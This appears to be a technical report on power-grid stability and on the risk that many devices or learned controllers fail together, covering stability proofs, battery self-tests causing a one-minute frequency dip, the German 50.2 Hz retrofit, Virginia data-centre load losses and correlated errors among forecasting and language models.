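On a larger grid, generators in different regions can swing against one another and pass energy back and forth. The full proof adds this energy to V, along with a small extra term that helps show that the disturbance decays exponentially. The proof covers starting states in which the phase angles of directly connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees, which includes almost all practical conditions.

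Voltage control needs a slope limit because the inverters in the model act in steps and can overshoot the target. For the two houses, V can be the sum of the squared errors. It falls by at least 36 per cent per step at a slope of 1.0, but can rise by 35 per cent at 1.2. The general proof in the voltage study has the same kind of conclusion, based on the eigenvalues of the system near its resting point.

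The frequency proof depends on a formula for V that holds only if the power lines have no losses. In *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability* (2021), Cui and Zhang addressed grids with losses. They trained one neural network to act as the Lyapunov function and penalised a second, the controller, for actions that failed to decrease that function. In their simulations, the penalty produced a stabilising controller with a lower value of the cost function. The penalty discourages violations but, unlike a restricted curve, does not rule them out.

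All three early studies come from researchers at the University of Washington, and all three rely on simulations.

### Imitating an expert in 2026

Reinforcement learning can need many trials. Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) use imitation learning instead in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*. Their expert is an optimisation program that is given the size of each disturbance in advance and finds the smallest amount of extra power from a wind turbine that will keep the frequency above a set limit. A neural network learns to reproduce those decisions from measurements of the turbine and a nearby diesel generator, without being given the size of the disturbance.

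The training alternates between two tasks until both produce the same network weights. The first adjusts the weights to match the expert more closely. The second searches for a Lyapunov function and for nearby weights that would make the function decrease at every step. To keep the second task manageable, the method replaces each neuron's curved response with upper and lower bounds, so the stability proof holds for any response between them.

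A preliminary test used a linear controller instead of a neural network. Without a stability constraint, the controller kept the frequency above the limit during the first dip, but the frequency then swung more and more widely. Checking only the depth of the first dip would have missed this instability. With the constraint, the frequency settled.

The neural network could reproduce the expert's decisions for disturbances of different sizes, but the linear controller couldn't. Kamal and colleagues tested the neural network on a detailed simulation of a *microgrid*, a small grid that can run separately from the main one. The microgrid had two 2 MW diesel generators and three 1 MW wind turbines. After a 0.75 MW disturbance, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the neural network, below the 59.5 Hz limit, and to about 59.5 Hz with it.

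The expert controller uses as little power as it can, which lets the frequency fall almost to its lower limit, and the controller trained to imitate it does the same. In tests on a simplified model, small prediction errors took the frequency slightly below the limit. Kamal and colleagues suggest training with a stricter limit.

They then gave the second generator and its turbine a learned controller too. Each controller used only its own measurements, and both generators stayed within the limit. This is close to the combination that the building studies did not test, since each controller seems to have been designed for a single generator and turbine but both affected the same microgrid. However, the stability proof covers only one controller on the simplified model. The result for two controllers comes from simulation and gives little evidence of what would happen with hundreds.

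Hardware tests have not filled this gap. The reinforcement-learning controller that ran on a real inverter in 2026 was tested on a laboratory bench with no other inverter to interact with.

### What the guarantees assume

A stability proof applies to a model of the grid. The voltage proof uses a linear model and requires the matrix X, which operators can estimate from smart-meter data collected over time, according to Cui and colleagues. But X can change when an operator reroutes power. If a new route doubled all the voltage effects in the two-house example, the slope limit would fall from 1.11 to 0.56. Previously stable inverters with a slope of 0.8 would then begin to produce growing voltage swings.

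The frequency proof doesn't depend on the grid's layout or on exact values for its inertia, but it assumes lines without losses, constant voltages and inverters that respond instantly. Cui and colleagues tested some of the complications the proof leaves out by running simulations with more detailed generator models and with the circuits that inverters use to measure frequency.

Delay is probably the most important omission. In the two-house example, using a voltage reading that is one step old halves the slope limit, to 0.56. The limit is also 0.56 if each inverter takes its total reactive power from a volt-var curve and applies it at the next step, instead of adjusting the previous value.

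For frequency, delay can defeat a response that has exactly the right shape. If inertia is the only other thing that slows the change, a delayed droop response is stable only when

total slope × delay < π × E / f₀

where E is the energy stored in the rotating machines and f₀ the nominal frequency. On the 200 gigawatt-second grid from the earlier examples, the right-hand side is about 12.6 gigawatt-seconds per hertz. Suppose that a million home batteries each change their power by 5 kW when the frequency moves by 0.2 Hz. Their total slope is 25 GW per hertz, so the swings grow once the delay exceeds about half a second. With half the inertia, a quarter of a second is enough. Every battery in this example has a monotone curve through zero. Natural damping would allow somewhat longer delays.

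Stability also depends on when the inverters act. In the voltage model, they all update at once. If the two houses took turns, with each inverter measuring the effect of its neighbour's last correction before making its own, any slope below 2 would be stable, the same limit as for one inverter alone.

The voltage guarantee holds only if every inverter stays within the common limit, including those from other manufacturers. If one house uses a slope of 1.0, which is within the limit, and its neighbour installs an inverter with a slope of 1.5, the swings grow by about 26 per cent per step. The new inverter would be stable alone, so its manufacturer might never discover the problem. The *Stage 5 Interim report* from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes experiments in which small consumer devices responded very differently to grid disturbances, particularly on weak grids. Inverters'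 responses also depended on when in the voltage wave the disturbance arrived, which current standards don't account for.

### Voltage oscillations in Australia

Unexplained voltage oscillations in Australia, which Parkinson tentatively linked to small-scale solar, became news on 1 December 2026. A search in early December found no document about them from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) and nothing that implicated a learned controller.

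AEMO's *West Murray Zone Power System Oscillations on 16 November 2021* (2022) describes one earlier incident of voltage oscillations, which occurred in Victoria at 6:05 a.m. and also affected New South Wales. The grid lost about 35 MW of generation, but no customers lost power.

AEMO's *Analysis of Sub Synchronous Oscillation in West Murray Zone Power System* warns that a growing oscillation is likely to trigger protection systems, which can disconnect customers, generators or even large parts of the grid. AEMO and other operators have seen oscillations become more frequent. They often occur when the grid is weak, either because a transmission line is out of service or because solar output is high and few conventional generators are running.

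Timing can help investigators connect an oscillation with solar power. Dominion Energy (2021) found an oscillation that appeared at sunrise and disappeared at sunset at several American substations with solar installations. Its frequency first seemed to be 8 Hz, but faster measurements showed it was 22 Hz. Instruments that take 30 readings a second would produce this error, because a 22 Hz oscillation sampled at that rate looks like an 8 Hz one. A daily pattern like this points to solar equipment, but it can't show whether the controllers are learned.

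The new oscillations matter partly because Australia plans to run its grid with fewer conventional generators. In South Australia, AEMO had been keeping at least two large ones online, along with four synchronous condensers, which are spinning machines that help stabilise the grid without generating power. AEMO's *Reduction of Minimum Synchronous Generators in South Australia* (2025) concluded that one generator would be enough when the network was intact and demand was above 600 MW. Below that level, voltage control still required two, although equipment due by mid-2026 could remove this requirement. The assessment predates the new oscillations, and the search found no AEMO document connecting them with South Australia. But AEMO's *2026 GPSRR* (2026), a review of risks to the national power system, lists voltage control among its four priorities.

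The South Australian assessment also applied a damping standard that requires oscillations to halve in size within five seconds. A controller with a Lyapunov guarantee may not meet this standard, because a disturbance that is certain to die out can still do so slowly. With a slope of 0.01, the two houses would be well within their stability limit, but a voltage error common to both would take 38 steps to halve. At one step per second, that would be more than seven times as long as the standard allows.

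## Batteries that act at the same second of every minute

The Australian voltage oscillations still have no established cause. Researchers have made more progress in explaining another regular disturbance, a slight dip in grid frequency that recurs once a minute in much of the world. Hartmann and colleagues attribute it mainly to computers' backup batteries, which briefly test themselves every minute. Their 2025 preprint has since appeared in *Nature Energy*, according to *Mystery of 60-Second Fluctuations in Power Grids Solved*, a press release from Forschungszentrum Jülich, the German research centre that led the work.

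The self-tests follow an ordinary schedule and involve no learning. They appear to be a synchronized response on real grids that requires no feedback loop.

### A dip in nine grids

The researchers calculated frequency spectra, which show how strongly a signal repeats at each period, for nine grids. The smallest was Iceland's, with about 400,000 customers, and the largest was Continental Europe's, with more than 400 million. The others were in Britain, the Nordic countries, the eastern and western United States, Australia, South Korea and Malaysia. All nine had a peak at exactly one minute. The published version seems to cover more grids, since heise online's *Was zuckt da im Stromnetz?* reports twelve.

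The dip also stays at the same second of the minute for years. A natural oscillation of the grid probably wouldn't do this, because its period would change as power stations connected and disconnected. Uncorrected clocks wouldn't do it either, since a clock that gains one second a day drifts by a full minute in two months. The devices responsible must therefore follow clocks that are regularly corrected.

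In most of the grids, the frequency drops at the start of the minute, a sign that demand briefly exceeds generation. In Continental Europe and the Nordic countries, it falls more gradually, for about half a minute. In Continental Europe, the pattern is weakest shortly after midnight and stays strong throughout the day.

The pattern grew substantially in both the Nordic data (2015 to 2020) and the British data (2014 to 2021). In the Nordic grid, its amplitude regularly exceeds 10 millihertz (mHz), or 0.01 Hz. This is tiny compared with 50 Hz, but it regularly activates the Nordic reserve for normal operation because that reserve has no deadband.

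### Meters on a research campus

Frequency recordings from the local distribution network run slightly ahead of those from the transmission grid, which suggests that the disturbance starts locally. Hartmann and colleagues looked for its source on the Jülich campus, where more than 80 meters record the power flowing to different buildings. The preprint lists the 13 meters with the most interesting results:

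| Building | Equipment on the metered transformers | One-minute pattern in active power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-performance computer | None |
| 1 | Backup battery and offices | Clear on two transformers, faint on two others |
| 2 | Offices | None, but a broad peak near 70 seconds |
| 3 | 1.5 MW backup battery | Clear |
| 4 | Backup battery, offices, solar panels, car chargers | Clear |
| 5 | Solar field | None |
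| 6 | Backup battery and offices | Clear |

The two rows for Building 1 help separate the effect of the computers from that of the batteries protecting them. The comparison is imperfect because noise in the readings from at least one transformer that showed no pattern could have hidden a weak one. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Power Grids On 5 Continents Pulse Every 60s* (2026) describes the same result in the published version, with the pattern appearing in four buildings, all with backup batteries, and in no buildings without them.

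The researchers measured narrow pulses of current at the terminals of the battery in Building 3 every minute, and the manufacturer confirmed that these were self-tests. The pulses were too small to see directly in the alternating current that the building drew, but they showed up in its spectrum. The researchers followed the one-minute component through two transformers to the campus's connection with the 110-kilovolt public grid.

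### Schedules and clocks

One campus can't shift the frequency of a continental grid. Shifting it would take tests in a great many buildings at the same second, because tests at random points in the minute would largely cancel out.

Devices connected to the internet commonly set their clocks by the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which corrects them to a worldwide standard. Controllers that run a test whenever the clock reads zero seconds will therefore all test at the same time. Accurate clocks don't align controllers that instead wait 60 seconds after each test, because each keeps whatever starting point it happened to have.

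The campus seems to have batteries of both kinds. In Buildings 1 and 4, demand peaked shortly after the start of each minute throughout more than three months of measurements. In Building 3, whose battery came from a different manufacturer, the peak drifted slowly through the minute.

On 8 October 2024, the researchers switched on NTP for the Building 3 battery. The drift grew to between five and seven seconds a day, although it should have stopped if clock correction alone aligned the tests. The timing jumped around midnight each day, apparently because the controller picks a new starting point daily. At that rate of drift, its tests pass through the whole minute in about 9 to 12 days.

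This result complicates the larger argument because the battery that the researchers traced most thoroughly isn't tied to the full minute, so the effects of many similar batteries would mostly cancel out. The batteries in Buildings 1 and 4 do stay aligned, but the preprint has no comparable measurements of the currents inside them. The evidence that shared clocks align the devices therefore comes mainly from the stability of the pattern, on the campus and in whole grids, rather than from switching NTP on and off. The drifting battery does show that manufacturers can avoid the problem by varying when the tests start.

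Learned controllers also run on schedules. The hotel cooling system of Ali and colleagues proposes new valve positions every five minutes. If thousands of such systems acted exactly on the five-minute mark, their power use would change at the same time, regardless of how each had learned to choose its settings. This is an inference from how conventional equipment behaves, and it depends on how developers implement the schedule.

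### Mallorca before and after

The Spanish island of Mallorca has its own grid frequency because its only link to the mainland grid uses direct current. Hartmann and colleagues found no one-minute pattern there in late 2019 but a clear one in 2025. They attribute the change to large batteries installed in 2024.

The evidence for the batteries is weak, although the timing fits. The preprint cites two reports. Judging by their titles, one is a 2024 announcement that a company would supply batteries, and the other is a May 2025 article about a project that was about to start construction. Neither title shows that large batteries were running when the researchers took their measurements. The two recordings were also more than five years apart, so the island's power stations and household devices could have changed too.

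### Why the pattern grew in Britain

A growing pattern could come from stronger pulses of demand or from a grid that reacts more to the same pulses. Britain's grid operator publishes estimates of inertia, which allowed Hartmann and colleagues to tell these apart. They treat the pattern as a sine wave with amplitude a and period T. Putting this into the swing equation without damping gives the amplitude of the power swing behind it:

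P = a × 4πE / (f₀ × T)

The preprint doesn't state a value for the stored energy E, so take the 200 gigawatt-second grid from the earlier examples. For an amplitude of 10 mHz,

P = 0.01 × 4π × 200 / (50 × 60) ≈ 0.0084 GW

or 8.4 MW. This assumes that the frequency rises 10 mHz above its average and falls 10 mHz below it. The preprint is inconsistent on this point: its main text defines amplitude as the full distance from lowest to highest, while its methods section halves that distance. If 10 mHz is the full distance, the power swing is 4.2 MW.

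In Britain, the frequency swing grew, but the calculated power swing did not grow significantly. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that falling inertia caused the increase in the frequency swing. The same 8.4 MW power swing on a grid with half the inertia would move the frequency by 20 mHz.

Leaving out damping makes the power estimate too low. Many loads draw less power when the frequency falls, and a minute is also long enough for reserves to respond. If these together supply D gigawatts for each hertz of deviation, the formula becomes

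P = a × √((4πE / (f₀ × T))² + D²)

On the example grid, the inertia term is 0.84 GW per hertz. With damping of 2 GW per hertz, a 10 mHz pattern would need a power swing of about 22 MW, more than twice the first estimate.

Leaving damping out of the formula could also hide growth in the pulses. Suppose that inertia falls from 200 to 160 gigawatt-seconds while the amplitude rises from 8 to 10 mHz. The formula then gives 6.7 MW in both cases, but if damping were constant at 2 GW per hertz, the power swing would have grown from about 17 to 21 MW.

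Seasonal variation in Britain provides some evidence that damping isn't that strong. The frequency pattern there also varies over the year, and this variation disappears once the researchers correct for inertia. If damping controlled the size of the pattern, that correction would be unlikely to remove the variation. Falling inertia is therefore probably the main reason for the growth, although the preprint doesn't rule out a modest increase in the pulses.

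It is similarly unclear why the pattern in Continental Europe grew by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 at the start of the COVID-19 lockdowns in spring 2020. Factories had shut down motors that normally contribute inertia, but internet traffic had also risen, which may have increased the use of backup power supplies at computing centres.

### Other devices and hydropower

Backup batteries may not be the only source. *Ein Softwarefehler?* (von Rekowski, 2026) describes synchronized battery routines as one cause among others. Hartmann and colleagues found a one-minute pattern in a smart oven, but only when someone used its timer; heating then started at the beginning of each minute. A laptop showed no such pattern, whether idle or streaming video. The campus solar field had a one-minute pattern in its reactive power, which the preprint does not explain.

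The daily pattern in Britain is harder to explain with self-tests. Even after the correction for inertia, the power swing is much larger during the day than at night and rises sharply at the start of the working day. Batteries presumably test themselves at night too, so either the effect of the tests varies with how people use the buildings, or other devices contribute during the day.

Hydropower turbines may amplify the pattern. Earlier Nordic studies, including a report by the region's grid operators, found that turbine control can strengthen swings with a period of about a minute. This can happen when the turbines respond late, because a response delayed by 15 seconds, a quarter of the cycle, counteracts the grid's inertia. If turbines on the example grid supplied 0.5 GW per hertz with this delay, a power swing of 3.4 MW would produce the 10 mHz pattern, compared with 8.4 MW without them.

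Local measurements hint at some amplification of this kind. In a week of recordings from 2019, the pattern was generally stronger at the edges of the Continental European grid, in Lisbon and Istanbul, than in Germany. The Bavarian village of Schaefstall was an exception, with unusually large amplitudes around 4 a.m., 4 p.m. and 9 p.m. Several hydropower plants and two large factories with their own gas power plants are nearby, but the researchers couldn't identify the cause.

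### Frequency deviations from trading blocks

The electricity market also makes equipment change its power at fixed times, though at longer intervals. Demand changes continuously, but companies sell power in blocks of constant power. Suppose that demand rises by 4 GW per hour on a weekday morning and that each hourly block matches the average demand in its hour. Just before the hour, generation is 2 GW too low. Just after the hour, when the next block has started, generation is 2 GW too high, so the frequency jumps. When demand is falling, the frequency drops instead. With quarter-hourly blocks, the mismatch would be at most 0.5 GW. Real power stations take time to change their output, which softens the steps.

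Europe's day-ahead market replaced hourly blocks with quarter-hourly ones on 1 October 2025. *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the Continental European frequency in the following three months with the same months of 2024. It uses a threshold of 75 mHz, the largest deterministic frequency deviation that the European association of grid operators considers acceptable.

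| October to December | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time at least 75 mHz above 50 Hz | 2.23 hours | 0.61 hours |
| Time at least 75 mHz below 50 Hz | 3.49 hours | 1.70 hours |
| Clock hours with a deviation above 75 mHz | 458 | 288 |
| Clock hours with a deviation above 100 mHz | 62 | 39 |
| Hourly swing, exceeded in one hour out of ten | 19 mHz | 14 mHz |
| Half-hourly swing, exceeded in one hour out of ten | 18 mHz | 13 mHz |
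| Quarter-hourly swing, exceeded in one hour out of ten | 19 mHz | 22 mHz |

The amplitudes in the last three rows are the square roots of the paper's energy values. They show that the reform moved part of the disturbance to a shorter period, because more power stations now change their output every 15 minutes.

The total time beyond 75 mHz was the lowest for those months in any year since 2015, excluding 2019, which had incomplete data. A gradual improvement is unlikely to explain this, because the total was relatively high, at nearly eight hours, from July to September 2025, just before the reform. However, the deviations had shrunk by a similar amount between 2017 and 2018. The reform probably accounts for much of the improvement, but three months of data can't establish exactly how much.

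Some hourly steps remain because operators of conventional power stations don't want to start up for only 15 minutes. They offer power in linked blocks of several quarter-hours, and many of these blocks still begin and end on the hour. The fastest changes in frequency also persisted, probably because they have other causes.

Predictable deviations are most dangerous when something else goes wrong at the same time. Böttcher and colleagues report that in January 2019 a technical error in the control system coincided with a large deviation caused by trading, and about 1.5 GW of load had to be disconnected in Continental Europe. The one-minute pattern is much smaller than the deviations caused by trading, but it adds to them.

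The reform also left a pronounced dip at 10 p.m. Böttcher and colleagues suggest that wind turbines are at least partly responsible. Stricter noise limits begin at that hour in Germany, so many turbines may slow down or stop together.

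## Devices that disconnect or err together

Many devices that disconnect to protect themselves or their local network follow a shared rule, like the German wind turbines that may slow down together at 10 p.m. If thousands of them have the same setting, a single disturbance can disconnect them all at once. Like the battery self-tests, this can happen without a feedback loop, but it can involve far more power. The two best-documented cases, in Germany and Virginia, involve conventional equipment.

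### Solar inverters set to 50.2 Hz

Until 2011, German rules required solar inverters on the low-voltage grid to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This is sensible for one inverter but dangerous when inverters across the country do it together, because losing too much generation at once turns a surplus of power into a shortage.

The German economics ministry (BMWi) estimates in *Grid-related ancillary services* that about 9 GW of Germany's solar power could have shut down abruptly on a sunny day. The reserve for the whole Continental European grid could cover only 3 GW. *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012), from the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E), puts the German figure at about 14 GW. The figures probably differ because they cover different systems. *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from FNN, a German technical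 body for electricity networks, also gives 9 GW, but only for the 315,000 newer systems above 10 kW. Four other countries had nearly 5 GW more with the same setting.

A rough calculation shows how the problem could have spread. ENTSO-E reports that a sudden 2 GW surplus raised the European frequency by up to 0.135 Hz. At the same ratio, losing 9 GW would lower it by about 0.6 Hz, from 50.2 to 49.6 Hz. That is below the 49.7 Hz at which Italian rules allowed another 11.5 GW of solar capacity to disconnect. According to BMWi, a further 27 GW of wind, biomass, hydroelectric and other plants would have shut down at 49.5 Hz. The real fall could have been steeper, since 9 GW is three times the reserve.

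In ordinary operation the frequency seldom came near 50.2 Hz. It drifted up to 50.16 Hz on 13 December 2011, but that was shortly before midnight, when solar panels produce nothing. ENTSO-E saw no severe risk except in exceptional events, such as the grid splitting into parts. The grid had split in 2003 and on 4 November 2006, and both times the frequency in one part rose above 50.2 Hz. In its 2012 report, ENTSO-E judged that the 2006 event would have ended in a total blackout with the solar capacity installed by then. It offered no simulation to support this and called for a detailed study.

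### Half a million systems to change

Germany changed the rule for new systems in 2011, but existing systems kept their old setting. Technicians had to visit most of them to change it, because remote maintenance was often possible only for systems well above 100 kW. FNN estimated the cost at €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 for each of the 315,000 systems.

The retrofit became compulsory in July 2012 under Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012). Where possible, the inverter had to reduce its power gradually as the frequency rose. If that would have meant replacing the inverter, the network operator could give it a new cut-off between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz. The ordinance required that these cut-offs be spread evenly across the affected capacity and that an inverter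 wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting. With 9 GW spread evenly over the 16 permitted values, each step would remove about 0.56 GW, well within the European reserve.

The last deadline for retrofitting solar systems was the end of 2014. *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen* (Döring, Beier and colleagues, 2018) reported that the 50.2 Hz retrofit was complete. By its count, the solar programme covered about 500,000 systems and 14.5 GW, including some on the medium-voltage grid. Between 2.65 and 3.35 GW could still disconnect at a critical frequency, compared with ENTSO-E's limit of 3.16 GW for Germany. Only Germany and Italy had carried out retrofit programmes by then. France, Belgium and the Czech Republic preferred to wait for the old inverters to go out of service.

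### Three voltage dips in Virginia

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load left the grid in northern Virginia after a fault on one power line. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reconstructs the sequence. A lightning arrestor failed and short-circuited the line. Protection equipment disconnected the line within milliseconds, then tried to reconnect it, as it normally does because many faults clear by themselves. This one was permanent, so each attempt caused another dip:

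| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 ms | Arrestor fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 ms | Both ends of the line reconnect |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 ms | One end tries again |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 ms | The other end tries again |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 ms | One end makes a last attempt |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 ms | The other end makes a last attempt |

During the dips, the voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. Data centres have backup batteries for such dips, and many of these batteries return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some data centres also count the dips, and typically three within a minute make the site switch to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. In slides from 2025, Bauer calls this "3 strikes you're out".

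About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip and stayed off for hours. The grid coped, with frequency peaking at 60.047 Hz and operators switching off equipment that had been raising the voltage. NERC found that the protection on the line had worked properly, and the data centres' controls also did what their owners had intended. The problem came from the two acting together, which no operator had anticipated.

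Whether and when a site disconnected depended on its exact rule for counting dips. The closest three dips in the table spanned 15.9 seconds, so a site that required three dips within ten seconds would have stayed connected. A site that required four dips within a minute would have disconnected only about five seconds later than the sites that did disconnect.

### A larger repeat in 2026

The large disconnection from the PJM grid on 22 July 2026 was unexplained that day but turned out to be similar. In preliminary findings presented in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), Dominion Energy traced it to a conductor that had pulled loose from a 230-kilovolt line. The line opened, and after several attempts to reconnect it, 2,970 MW of data-centre load switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect about a minute later. The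 net loss was roughly 3,800 MW, and the frequency reached 60.092 Hz.

The timing of the first loss would fit a counting rule, but the preliminary findings don't mention one and give a broader likely cause, the data centres' sensitivity to voltage. The second loss was a different kind of failure. A shared setting had led to a cascade, in which the first group's disconnection created the disturbance that disconnected the second.

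This was at least the third such loss in the area. Another, on 17 February 2025, was about 1,500 MW, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. Utility Dive cites a NERC figure of 1,800 MW for a loss that month. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC counted two data-centre losses above 1,000 MW across its territory in 2025 and many more above 100 MW.

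NERC published its review of the Virginia event in January 2025 and recommended precautions in an alert that September. Replies to that alert showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads. In May 2026, NERC issued its most serious type of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It sets out seven "essential actions", including better models of data centres and fault recorders at their sites. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August but faced no penalty for failing to act.

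On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the first ones passed NERC's final ballot in October. They would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to the commission in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

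NERC's first standards were not expected to specify what disturbances a data centre must withstand without disconnecting, and PJM does not expect those requirements until 2027. PJM has therefore proposed its own rules (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026), which would take effect on 16 January 2027 and give existing sites a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10 GW of this kind of load.

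### Why multiplying small probabilities fails

Reliability calculations often assume that devices fail independently. Suppose 500 backup units supply 3 MW each, a size within NERC's typical range for large units, for a total of 1,500 MW. Each has a 1 per cent chance of disconnecting from the grid during a fault. Under that assumption, 5 units disconnect on average, a total of 15 MW. The chance that at least 420 disconnect, enough to account for the 1,260 MW lost at the third dip, is about 1 in 10⁷⁴⁶. Even if each unit had a 50 per cent chance of disconnecting, the chance would be only about 1 in 10⁵⁶.

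Engineers deal with this by adding a shared cause. In the simplest version, a fraction β of each device's failures comes from an event that affects every device. If p is the chance that any one device fails, the chance that all n fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β) × p)ⁿ

The second term is the chance of separate failures and quickly becomes negligible as n grows, while the first doesn't depend on n at all. For p = 1 per cent, the chance that all the devices fail is:

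| Devices | All failures independent | One failure in ten from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 1,000 |

Devices beyond the second add almost no protection. If the area had 100 faults a year, all 500 units would disconnect at the same time about once a decade.

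The standard deviation also obscures the risk of a very large loss. With β = 0.1, the correlation between any two units is about 0.1, and the formula for correlated devices gives a standard deviation of about 47 MW. A 1,500 MW loss is more than 30 standard deviations from the average, so an engineer who assumed a bell-shaped distribution would dismiss it.

β is hard to estimate from operating records, which may contain no shared failures simply because the trigger has never occurred. ENTSO-E made this point about solar inverters, whose unsuitable settings could stay hidden as long as the frequency remained within 0.2 Hz of nominal. Inspecting the settings would have revealed the problem. NERC's May 2026 alert accordingly asks planners to look for faults that could take many data centres off the grid at once, and to treat each combined loss as a single event in their studies.

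### How learned controllers could share an error

In both cases, an engineer could look up the threshold. A learned controller may have no such number, because its response depends on thousands or millions of fitted parameters. Two controllers with different parameters could still react in the same wrong way to an unusual situation. Whether they do must mostly be inferred, but several likely causes are easy to identify.

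Controllers can err together because they were trained on the same data. Battery controllers in the same market will often learn from the same public price history. If that history contains no week of extreme cold with little wind, none of them will have learned what to do in one, even if their developers used different algorithms.

Simulators can spread an error in a similar way. Hirth reviewed 18 home-battery simulations from many separate teams, and all left out the batteries' effect on the wholesale price.

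A shared weather forecast can make controllers err together even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose a million homes each leave 3 kWh of space in their batteries for solar power that a forecast wrongly predicts. That evening, the batteries are 3 GWh short in total, and the homes draw an extra gigawatt from the grid for three hours. Buying forecasts from different suppliers may not help much if their models were trained on the same records. Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, for example, were both trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather produced in Europe.

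Developers can also start from a general forecasting model trained by another company, such as Google's TimesFM or Amazon's Chronos, and adapt it to a building or battery. Adapting the model may correct errors that show up in local data, but is less likely to correct a weakness that appears only in conditions the site has never experienced.

Errors spread to many devices fastest through software updates. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A fleet of home batteries that accepts remote updates could receive a bad control policy just as quickly. It could also receive the correction quickly if the devices stayed online, whereas German technicians needed years to visit the country's solar systems.

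### Algorithmic monoculture

A shared model can be attractive even when everyone would be better off with variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved a result of this kind in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two employers hire from the same applicants, and each can rank them with a common algorithm or rely on its own, less accurate assessment. If both use the algorithm, the employer that chooses second takes the best remaining applicant from the same ranking, so it repeats any mistake in that ranking. With an independent assessment, it might have found a strong applicant whom the algorithm ranked too low.

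Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under fairly general conditions, each of two employers can do better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two together would hire better people if neither used it. This loss occurs in normal operation, without a sudden shock or faulty update, even though the algorithm is more accurate.

The theorem concerns rankings of applicants, but the same conflict can arise on a grid. Suppose ten companies each operate 100 MW of batteries. If each relies on its own forecasts, it charges at the wrong time on 10 per cent of days, independently of the others. If they all use a shared forecasting service, it is wrong on only 5 per cent of days, but on those days all ten charge at the wrong time.

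| | Separate forecasts | Shared forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which a given company errs | 10% | 5% |
| Average power charging at the wrong time | 100 MW | 50 MW |
| More than 500 MW at the wrong time | about once in 19 years | one day in 20 |

Switching to the service halves each company's own errors. But if the cost to the grid grows with the square of the misplaced power, the shared forecast makes the average cost about 2.6 times higher. In this example, the companies would have little reason to switch back unless they had to pay that cost.

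### Shared mistakes in language models

The most extensive recent measurements of shared errors concern large language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using test questions and a job-application screening task. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if each had picked at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

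Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers' measure of similarity excludes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. By this measure, more capable models tended to be more alike.

These findings undermine the assumption that training by separate companies guarantees independent errors, but they don't provide a value for β or r on a power grid. Language models learn from largely overlapping collections of internet text, while a building controller may learn mainly from its own building. Some test questions may also have one especially plausible wrong answer, which would increase agreement. The studies compared answers to fixed questions, whereas a controller's error changes the temperature or battery charge it must respond to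 next.

Control also differs in a less reassuring way, because a battery can err in only two directions, by drawing too much power or too little. Two batteries that err at random therefore agree half the time. If 10,000 batteries are each off by 5 kW, and any two of them err in the same direction 60 per cent of the time, agreement is only ten percentage points above chance, which means a correlation of 0.2. The standard deviation of the combined error is then about 22 MW, compared with 0.5 MW if the directions were independent. The 60 per cent is an assumption for illustration and is not derived from the language-model result.

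### Local data, different hardware and different vendors

Controllers trained on local data should vary more than language models do, because houses differ in insulation, solar panels and daily habits. Ju and Crozier's simulation supports this view, as its batteries behaved more differently across locations under reinforcement learning than under simple rules. Variation among ordinary devices can also help. ENTSO-E expected that if the frequency rose slowly past 50.2 Hz, not all the solar inverters would disconnect, because their measurements and delays differed slightly.

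But local variation has a limited effect on forecast errors. Suppose each controller's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of its average load, and an independent local part with a standard deviation of 30 per cent. Across 10,000 controllers, the local errors average out to 0.3 per cent of the fleet's load, but the shared error stays at 10 per cent.

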